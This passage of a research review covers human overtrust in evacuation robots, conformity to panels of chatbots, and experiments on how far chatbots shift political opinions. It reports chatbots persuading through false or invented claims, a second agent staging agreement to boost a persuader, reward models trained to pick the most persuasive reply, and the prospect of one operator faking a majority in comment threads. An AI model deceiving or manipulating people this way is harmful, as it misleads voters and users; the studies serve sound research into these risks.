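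Participants could have followed the robot because they felt obliged to. The online participants read that they could take any path they wished and that their payment did not depend on their choice. Georgia Tech's account of the mock fire includes no such assurance. Participants there had agreed to follow the robot and knew that its guidance was being tested. When it lit up and pointed, they could easily have taken this as the next part of the study. The robot's authority would then have come from the experimenter, as it may have in the obedience experiments.

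People do cooperate with robots when they don't know they are in an experiment, and so can't be trying to complete one. Wagner's slides describe a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door, shortly after they had received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. In interviews, 15 students said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. But opening a door is a small favour, and many students might have done the same for a person.

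Following the robot in the mock fire may also have been reasonable. The smoke was in the hallway that participants had come in through. A robot labelled for emergencies was pointing the other way, so they could sensibly infer that there was a safer exit in that direction. The back exit was real, so the 26 people who followed the robot there would have got out. This explanation is weaker for the dark room, where participants could see no exit, but only six people faced that choice.

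The most useful clue may be that, according to Wagner's slides, participants in the building focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. Without seeing another way out, they would have found it hard to act on any distrust of the robot. On screen, the sign was plainly visible, and 126 of the 149 people who did not follow the robot went to the nearby marked exit.

### A crowd running the other way

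A later virtual experiment supports this explanation. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) put 480 online participants in a virtual office and gave them 40 seconds to escape. A robot had earlier led them either directly to a meeting room or in a figure of eight around an office. When the emergency began, they could see neither of the two exits.

For half of them, a single robot led the way to an exit ("shepherding"). For the rest, three stationary robots each pointed to the next robot or to the exit ("handoff"). In half the conditions, a crowd of animated people ran in the opposite direction. Each condition had about 60 participants.

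| Share who followed the robot's directions | After good guidance | After bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One leading robot, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| One leading robot, crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Handoffs, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Handoffs, crowd running the other way | 2% | 3% |

When there was no crowd, the earlier mistake reduced the share of participants who followed the robot by 15 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p is about .08 on a standard test). The reduction was 33 points when there was a crowd to follow instead, and 47 points in the 2015 study, where a sign showed another exit. Participants judged the guidance about equally harshly in the two studies. In 2015, 64% did not think the robot had done a good job, and in a pilot test for the 2020 study, 64% rated the guidance as bad.

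So an earlier mistake may matter mainly when people can see an alternative. If few people in the real building noticed the exit sign, the mistake should have had a fairly small effect there, too small to detect with 13 people. But this compares separate experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible. This explanation also doesn't account for why everyone followed the robot in the building, when only 60% to 75% did in the virtual office without a crowd. Politeness, obligation and the robot's physical presence could all have contributed.

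The crowd's influence was large even when the robot had made no mistakes, but people had some reason to follow the crowd. Nayyar and Wagner note that a crowd gives participants information they don't otherwise have. People running towards a hallway suggest there is an exit at the end of it. The experiment can't separate this informational conformity from a wish to stay with the group.

### Does it help if the robot explains itself?

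In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested messages that a robot could give people who had seen it make a mistake and now saw a crowd running the other way. They tried each message on about 60 people in the same virtual office and took their figure for a silent robot from the earlier experiment.

| The robot's message | Share who followed it |
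|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, adding "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, adding "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, adding "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The wording comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people comply more with a request if it includes a reason, even an empty one. Nayyar and colleagues suggest that empty reasons also work when a robot gives them. Only the last two messages did significantly better than no message, so the data don't establish this, as Nayyar and colleagues partly acknowledge.

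When the robot claimed to know the closest exit, people followed it about as often as a robot that had made no mistake (45%). A much longer explanation did no better than a short one (39% against 42%) and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

The exits were equally far in this study and about equally far in the 2015 one. In both, the robot persuaded people with a false claim about distance that they had no time to check. A short explanation from a reliable robot could save lives, but it would make an unreliable robot more dangerous.

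### Robots in real crowds

Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes another team's experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated evacuation. About 12% of the evacuees followed it. According to Wagner, this was then the only experiment outside his own group's research to test a physical evacuation robot on people.

The figure is very different from 26 out of 26, but the two may be compatible because participants in the Georgia Tech experiment chose with no crowd to follow, while people in a group can follow one another. A robot can also be useful without attracting everyone. Deadly crushes can form when a whole crowd heads for the same exit, and Nayyar and Wagner cite research showing that these are less likely if even some people go elsewhere. The robot in the other team's experiment shortened evacuation times.

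People may also delay leaving because they have something else to do. In *Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people collected items for money in a virtual school and lost the money if they didn't escape within three minutes. A robot that kept moving towards the exit got people out more effectively than one that waited for them, but only the first time they did the task. The robot's route was correct, so the experiment doesn't test overtrust.

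### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No direct replication of the 2016 experiment seems to exist. A replication would need to stage a physical emergency and use a robot that participants had already seen guide people badly.

The closest study comes from Wagner's later laboratory at Pennsylvania State University. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. The robots guided them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed. That percentage matches 101 of 106 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 98% if each person decided independently. People in groups probably did not, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

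*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one condition in which an experimenter introduced each participant to the robot, said that it would guide them to the task, and left. The robot led the participant to a room with cubicles, and the alarm went off four minutes after they sat down to read. A person controlled the robot remotely, as at Georgia Tech, and both exits had signs. Of the 14 people in this condition, 12 followed the robot.

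These results are strong evidence that people follow a robot when an alarm goes off in a real building. They provide little evidence about unreliable robots, because in the procedure the researchers describe, the robot led people to the room without making a mistake.

They do suggest that virtual experiments underestimate how many people follow. Some of the physical conditions used several robots instead of one, and 95% of people still followed overall. In the virtual office, at most 27% followed when one robot handed them off to another. The physical evacuations were also faster with several robots. The virtual experiments may still be right about what makes people more or less likely to follow, but their percentages are a poor guide to how many people would follow a robot in a real building. Wagner argues that researchers should back up simulation results with real-world experiments.

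His group has planned some of the missing tests. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) proposes running evacuations in both virtual reality and a physical building, which could show how much of the gap comes from the medium. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes plans for physical evacuations in which confederates ignore the robot, or the robot changes its directions on the way. Penn State's *CAREER* project aims to build evacuation robots that help people judge how far to trust them.

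*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a virtual study from the University of Bristol with 56 participants, addresses a different problem by comparing ways for robots to get out of people's way during an evacuation.

A virtual reality design best addresses the doubts about the mock fire. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues have participants wear a headset and tour two university buildings with a robot. In the first building, the robot tells them they can go anywhere and that any visible exit will work, so that they don't assume they must follow it. In the second, it makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. It then recommends hiding rather than escaping through nearby exits, and finally tries to lead participants towards a distant exit close to the gunman.

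In a comparison condition, the robot switches off when the attack begins, which shows what people do without its advice. The researchers report that participants take the simulated attack seriously, but they don't say how many follow the robot. If people went towards the gunman much more often with an active robot than without one, it would be less likely that people follow the robot out of a sense of obligation or because they don't realise they can use the nearby exits.

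## Does a group of chatbots exert peer pressure?

When several chatbots agree, people can feel some pressure to agree too, but the evidence that this pressure changes their opinions is weak. On questions with a right answer, people follow a unanimous AI panel far more often than a split one, mainly because they seem to treat agreement as evidence that the answer is correct. Relying on agreement can mislead them, because AI advisers that share a model or training data tend to make the same mistakes.

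### Do five chatbots count as five opinions?

Several chatbots that agree could sway people more than one, through informational or normative conformity, but people have less reason for either than in a human group. Five chatbots with different names may all run on the same large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind current chatbots. If so, the other four's agreement adds little evidence, as with robots that share a program, and their owner could create a hundred more. People also have little reason to fear rejection by chatbots.

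If the CASA hypothesis is right, names and faces could be enough to make people respond to several chatbots as a social group, perhaps without thinking about it. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) summarises earlier experiments with artificial persuaders, which gave mixed results. Fujiwara and colleagues (2009) found that adding persuaders made participants feel alienated and reduced persuasion. Kantharaju and colleagues found that several agents could be more persuasive than one, especially when people watched the agents persuade each other.

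### One, three or five chatbots with the same arguments

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, varied the number of chatbots while keeping the arguments the same. The 94 participants talked with one, three or five chatbots about whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The chatbots had cartoon faces, and participants knew they were talking to AI. The chatbots took the participant's side on one question and the opposite side on the other. A single chatbot gave all the scripted arguments, while groups of three or five took turns giving them. The chatbots used GPT-4 only to add short reactions to what participants wrote.

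People who talked with three chatbots that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked with one such chatbot moved 0.16 points away from its view (p < .05). Five chatbots did not move people significantly further towards their view than one did.

This result is fragile. The number of chatbots mattered for the question about video games but not for the one about cars. Song and colleagues also made four comparisons between the groups, one for each topic when the chatbots agreed with participants and one for each when they disagreed. A standard correction for four tests requires a p-value below .0125, but the two significant results had p-values of about .02 and .03.

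The evidence that people felt pressure is stronger. On a seven-point scale of normative influence, people with five chatbots averaged 3.8 for the car question and 3.7 for the video game question, compared with 3.1 and 2.9 for people with one. In written answers, one person in the one-chatbot group reported pressure, as did four in the three-chatbot group and six in the five-chatbot group. One of them felt excluded from a clique.

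Some of this difference may have other causes. The group with five chatbots was almost seven years younger on average, and within that group younger people reported more pressure. If pressure falls with age at the rate Song and colleagues estimate for the car question, age would account for about a third of the difference. Two people said they felt like outsiders when they heard that all the chatbots agreed. One of them blamed the host, a separate chatbot that led the discussion. Without a host drawing attention to the agreement, people might have felt less pressure.

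The number of chatbots made no significant difference to how much people said the chatbots' information had influenced them. Song and colleagues conclude that the group exerted normative but not informational influence, perhaps because people see several chatbots as one system repeating itself. The task may matter just as much, since participants were giving opinions and gained nothing by being right.

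The researchers also suggest that five chatbots provoked a backlash, in which people resist because they feel their freedom to decide is threatened. They did not measure this feeling, and their other results offer little support for the explanation. When the chatbots disagreed with participants, opinions did not become significantly more extreme, and 37% of the group with five chatbots said their opinion had changed to some extent, compared with 29% for three and 18% for one.

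Opinions became more extreme when five chatbots agreed with the participant, moving 0.58 points further from the middle of the scale, compared with 0.13 points for three chatbots (p < .01). But a single chatbot produced a shift of 0.25 points, so the effect did not rise steadily with the number of chatbots.

### When the chatbots disagree with each other

The chatbots in that study always agreed with one another. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, tested what happens when chatbots disagree. They drew on the psychologist Serge Moscovici, who argued that a majority gets people to agree outwardly, while a consistent minority makes them rethink their views. He called the second process conversion, and thought it was slower but changed beliefs more lastingly.

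Each of the 127 participants discussed two statements with three agents based on GPT-4o. One statement was factual, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other was about values, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. Lee and Lee call these the informative and normative tasks. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 before the discussion and after each of its four rounds. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. The third condition started the same way, but the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

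The table gives the results after the last round. The distances and net movements come from the coefficients of the published statistical models.

| | Three opponents | One opponent | Opposition spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: distance moved in either direction | 39 points | 28 points | 24 points |
| Facts: net movement towards the opposing view | 16 points | 14 points | 8 points |
| Facts: changed sides at least once | 46% | 26% | 37% |
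| Values: distance moved in either direction | 16 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| Values: net movement towards the opposing view | 5 points | −2 points | −2 points |
| Values: changed sides at least once | 12% | 9% | 9% |

On the factual statements, people's opinions moved significantly further when all three agents opposed them. But many people moved away from the agents' position or back and forth, so the net movement was about the same as with a single opponent. The share of people who changed sides did not differ significantly either (p = .14). Unanimous opposition therefore made opinions shift more but did not clearly persuade more people. On the value statements, the arrangement of the agents made no significant difference.

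Some of the differences are probably noise. The second and third conditions were identical for the first two rounds, but after one round people had moved 19 points in one and 11 in the other. The experiment also had no group without agents. Some of the movement on facts may be learning, since someone who thinks koalas are bears should change their mind when an agent correctly explains that they are marsupials.

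The agents also may not always have followed their assigned roles. One participant, whose three agents were all supposed to disagree with them, wrote that the AIs had "aligned with what I already thought".

To separate outward agreement from real change, Lee and Lee asked participants whether pressure had made them answer against their true beliefs, and whether those beliefs had changed. They use "compliance" only for answering against one's beliefs under pressure, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Neither rating differed significantly between the three conditions. Average ratings were much higher for changed beliefs (4.6) than for compliance (2.2), so people mostly did not think they had yielded to pressure, though they may have been wrong or unwilling to admit it. Lee and Lee did not ask them again later, so the study can't show that any change lasted, and it offers only a hint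 of Moscovici's conversion.

On factual statements, people who saw the opposition spread ended up more confident than those who faced a single opponent throughout. One participant wrote, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." Others found the sudden switches confusing or suspicious. The agents had changed sides because they were instructed to, so their growing agreement was not evidence that the minority was right.

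### Panels of advisers that are right 70% of the time

Agreement among chatbots should matter more when people are trying to get the right answer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Yuta Tsuchiya and Yukino Baba recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They answered alone, then answered again after reading advice from one, three or five AIs.

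The advisers were decision trees, not chatbots. A decision tree is a simple model that reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each adviser was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote only the explanations.

Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time. With three advisers, they got 73.7% of the income cases right, compared with 70.6% with one (p = .012). In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one (p = .002). These gains amount to one or two extra correct answers in 50. Panel size made no significant difference in the reoffending task, and people did not do significantly better with five advisers than with one in any task.

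How often people switched to the AI's answer depended on whether the advisers agreed with each other. Larger panels did not make people switch significantly more often overall. The next table shows how often people who disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer.

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
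| Three, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

This looks much like Asch's pattern. Three unanimous advisers had more influence than one, adding two more made little difference, and a dissenter reduced the group's influence. The drop in influence between a 5–0 and a 4–1 split was significant for reoffending and dating, but not for income.

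The causes are probably different, though. The predictions had only two possible answers, so a dissenting adviser always agreed with any participant who disagreed with the majority, and it also gave a written argument for that answer. Tsuchiya and Baba also did not assign dissent at random. Dissent occurred when the decision trees disagreed about a case, and the cases on which they agreed may have been clearer.

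A simple calculation helps to distinguish peer pressure from sensible weighing of advice. If all advisers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each dissenter cancels out one member of the majority, so only the size of the lead matters. A 3–2 split should then count as much as a single adviser, and a 4–1 split as much as a unanimous three. But in all three tasks, people followed a 3–2 majority less often than a single adviser, and a 4–1 majority less often than a unanimous three. Pressure from the number of advisers in the majority should have had the opposite effect. People seem to have given dissent more weight than the calculation does, although differences between the cases could also explain this.

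The advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their mistakes were not independent. If they had been, a unanimous panel of three that contradicted a participant would have been right about 88% of the time. In the income task, people switched to such a panel's answer 84% of the time but ended up right only 57% of the time. The panel was right in at most 73% of these cases, and that assumes it was right every time people didn't switch. When participants were right and all three advisers were wrong, the participants switched 79% of the time.

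Tsuchiya and Baba think that both informational and normative conformity played a part. There is good evidence for informational conformity, including comments from several participants that the majority seemed more likely to be correct. The case for normative conformity is weaker. Participants' average rating of the pressure they felt was between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and it did not increase significantly with the size of the panel. The researchers also tested 18 correlations between switching and either felt pressure or the AI's perceived intelligence. Three were significant, but about one would be expected by chance.

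They then gave a panel of three advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone. On average, this did not significantly change participants' accuracy, their reliance on the advisers or the pressure they felt. They compared 88 new participants with people who had already used the plain panel, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two panels.

None of these three studies included a group of people giving the same answers or advice, so they can't show whether a group of chatbots has more or less influence than a human group of the same size.

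### Staging an agreement

A company could use a second chatbot to make the first look more convincing. Sasaki and Inaba tested this with 480 people in online conversations where a GPT-4.1 agent urged them to improve their eating habits. In three of the four conditions, a second agent called Yuu took part as a fellow listener. Yuu acted sceptical at first, then either agreed on the third turn or stayed sceptical to the end.

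A sceptical AI companion made the persuader less effective, while a compliant one added little or nothing. This is a narrower conclusion than the title suggests, which is that people follow an AI that gives in. Compared with people who had no fellow listener, people's attitudes changed 0.36 points less on a five-point scale when Yuu held out (p < .05), and not significantly more when Yuu gave in. A friendly chat with Yuu beforehand made its surrender more effective, but even then the result was not significantly better than with no Yuu.

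Participants' ratings of how far they had accepted the message did jump at the point where Yuu gave in. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, while rereading it. Before the conversation, they had also practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

A single AI may be enough to exert peer pressure if it gives reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), people answered moral dilemmas after hearing either six human confederates or one supposed AI. A hidden person played the AI's recorded answers. The AI had less influence than the six people when it gave only its answer, but nearly as much when it added a sentence or two of justification.

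The participants in these experiments knew or believed that the agents were AI. Readers of a comment thread may not know that chatbots are posting, and would then have good reason to count ten accounts as ten people. Research on human groups is probably a better guide to how those readers would respond. One operator could create the appearance of a majority in the thread at little cost, even if people would resist the same chatbots after learning they were AI.

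People who know they are talking to AI still try to judge whether the agents are independent. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, analysed the written comments from their experiment with 127 people. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and kept their own view. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and put more trust in the one that disagreed. A faked consensus may therefore fail if the agents sound scripted, but it could be harder to recognise as fake if they vary their arguments and include a planted dissenter.

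Lee and Lee propose that interfaces show whether agents share sources or memory. An experiment could test such labels by giving all participants the same agents and arguments but telling only half of them that one model wrote everything. If people told this still gave more weight to five agreeing agents than to one, a mistaken belief that the agents were independent could not explain it. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes a suitable setting, a network of 25 participants who read their neighbours' statements about red meat and disease without knowing which neighbours are AI.

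## How far can a chatbot change political opinions and beliefs?

Talking to a chatbot for about ten minutes can move people's views on a policy by around ten points on a 100-point scale, towards the side the chatbot argues for. The shift was smaller in the 2024 US presidential race, where most voters already had firm opinions. In most studies, more than half of the effect disappears within weeks, and only a small part is left after ten months. Chatbots now persuade people better than expert human debaters in text conversations, apparently because they make far more claims in the same time, some of them false. Their effect on elections depends heavily on how many voters talk to them, and few people accept when invited.

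### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments use an attitude scale and a control group. Participants usually rate their opinion before and after exchanging a few rounds of messages with the chatbot. Because researchers assign people to groups at random, a difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the persuasion.

Other experiments have no neutral control group and compare two chatbots that argue for opposite sides. As with the political questions in Franzen and Mader's conformity experiment, the gap between the groups combines two opposite influences, so the effect of one chatbot is, on average, smaller than the gap. Press reports sometimes describe such a gap as the effect of a single chatbot.

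### Three elections and a ballot measure

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots during real campaigns. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and they knew it was an AI. In conversations about policies, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to a Cornell University account, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

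In Lin and colleagues' tables for the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the gap between the effects of the two opposing chatbots was 10.0 points among 1,530 Canadians and 9.9 among 2,118 Poles. These gaps were over three times as large as the 2.9-point gap in the United States. Each chatbot therefore probably moved Canadians and Poles by about five points on average, although Waldron reports shifts of about ten.

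Some of the difference between countries may come from the topic. In Canada and Poland, people discussed the policy issue they had named as most important to them. Some of the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities instead, and these had about half as much effect as the ones about policy. But even the American policy conversations produced a gap of only about four points. Americans had also known about Trump for years, so a chatbot had little new to tell them.

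The largest shifts were on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked with a chatbot that favoured the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those in a control group. This comparison included only 99 people, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6 to 24 points. Strong supporters moved 5.6 points the other way after hearing the case against. The same conversations had no significant effect on attitudes to legalising cannabis, perhaps because people had heard that debate many times.

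A shift on a preference scale doesn't necessarily change a vote, so Lin and colleagues also asked Americans how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) say a realistic estimate of the effect of political advertising is less than one point. The comparison is only rough because that estimate comes from different experiments.

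### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested which features of a chatbot make it most persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 large language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Across all the versions tested, the conversations shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

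| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
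| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Among models post-trained by their developers, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The newer of two GPT-4o versions had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are thought to be considerably larger. The two GPT-4o versions were probably the same size, so the difference between their effects seems to come from OpenAI's post-training.

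The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training aimed directly at persuasion. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no significant difference. For the other method, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model selected one. This method made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group without access to the most advanced AI could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, though it would first need thousands of conversations with measured changes in opinion.

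### Tailoring and conversation

Personalisation increased persuasion much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave the models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party, but no method added more than one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues likewise found that the chatbot was not significantly less persuasive when it did not personalise its arguments.

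*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) points to a possible reason why tailoring brought only a small benefit in the British experiments. Tailoring depends on different groups responding differently to the same message, and researchers dispute whether they do. If an argument about waiting times works equally well on young and old voters, a chatbot gains nothing by knowing someone's age. The British results suggest that people mostly respond to the same arguments.

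*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, it found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the gain of about three points in the British experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say that recent studies without such a gain were smaller, and a difference of three points is easy to miss in a small study.

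It is also unclear whether the gain comes from the exchange itself or from the amount of material, since a seven-turn conversation can contain much more than a 200-word message. To test this, researchers could ask some people to read the chatbot's side of someone else's conversation. If these readers changed their minds as much as the people who took part, the gain would not depend on being able to reply.

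### Many claims, some of them false

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested eight strategies, and telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Some strategies based on psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim a model made was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues told chatbots to avoid facts, the gap between the opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

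Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, suggest that the number of claims matters because each claim may add a little, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, whatever the arguments are. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

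Telling the chatbots to use facts also made their claims less accurate. In the 2025 British experiments, an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals judged 81% of all claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to focus on information. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. These chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or almost seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim per conversation for an average version.

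The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. According to Waldron, Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing others.

Persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. Among models with the same post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by about five percentage points without making them less persuasive. Developers who wanted to could therefore probably avoid some of the loss in accuracy.

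Participants were poor judges of their conversation partner's accuracy, however. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked whether the partner had lied or made things up, the answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones in all three countries. Their AI fact-checker sometimes penalised one-sidedness as well as error. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Trump's integrity and another praising Harris's openness, partly for bias. The scores are therefore hard to read as a simple count of falsehoods, but Waldron reports that politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference in accuracy between left and right.

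### Facts don't help every model

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that the same instruction to use information did not make chatbots more persuasive overall. They ran two experiments on immigration and the minimum wage, with 19,145 Americans and seven newer models. They measured the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so their figures can't be compared with points on an attitude scale.

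| Model | With a plain instruction | With the information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Gemini 3 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 11 |
| Grok 4 (second experiment) | 10 | 14 |

The individual figures are imprecise, but the drop for GPT-5 is probably not due to chance, because the instruction also made GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, less persuasive in the first experiment.

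Chen, Kalla and Le then had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Naming sources and giving numbers had no significant relation to how far people changed their minds. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone contact a state representative, had the strongest positive relation. But a chatbot may be more likely to make them after someone has already begun to change their mind. The researchers accept that they can't tell from these ratings what caused the persuasion.

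They also question Lin and colleagues' test, because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the British experiments, where models that made more claims were more persuasive without any such ban. Perhaps extra facts help less when a model already uses many. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 added about as much as going from 20 to 40. An instruction that adds facts but removes moral arguments or practical suggestions could then make a model less persuasive.

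### Chatbots against advertisements

Evidence that chatbots persuade better than existing campaign methods is recent. An earlier Yale University study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found no such advantage. In its first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally good at increasing support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees. The second compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The advertisements did as well as the chatbot on one measure and slightly better on another.

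By August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le had found that four newer chatbots raised support on immigration by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. They had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so they used an estimate from the Yale study. Their second experiment, with the newest models, had no advertisement. The only direct evidence that chatbots outperform advertisements is therefore on immigration.

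The conversations also took more attention than the advertisement, which lasted a minute at most. A typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. Judging by the teacher's video, a campaign that could get ten minutes of a voter's time might do better with a longer film than with a short advertisement.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, as well as professional canvassers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament among online workers. The top persuaders could win £1,000. British participants discussed one of ten policies by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

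| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best online workers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. During the coaching, they practised against the AI, reviewed their earlier conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more claims, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

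The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. The chatbots averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

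This suggests that the AI was no better at arguing, word for word, than a well-prepared expert. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The rules may also have held the humans back by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. The gap might be much smaller in a spoken debate, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second.

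The researchers also tested whether people would give up money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, they gave about 21p more after talking with the AI and 7p more after talking with a canvasser. Donating costs people money, so it is better evidence of persuasion than a rating, but the amounts were too small for us to infer much about large gifts or votes.

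### How long does the change last?

Follow-up surveys suggest that people lose much of the change within about a month, but that a small part can last much longer.

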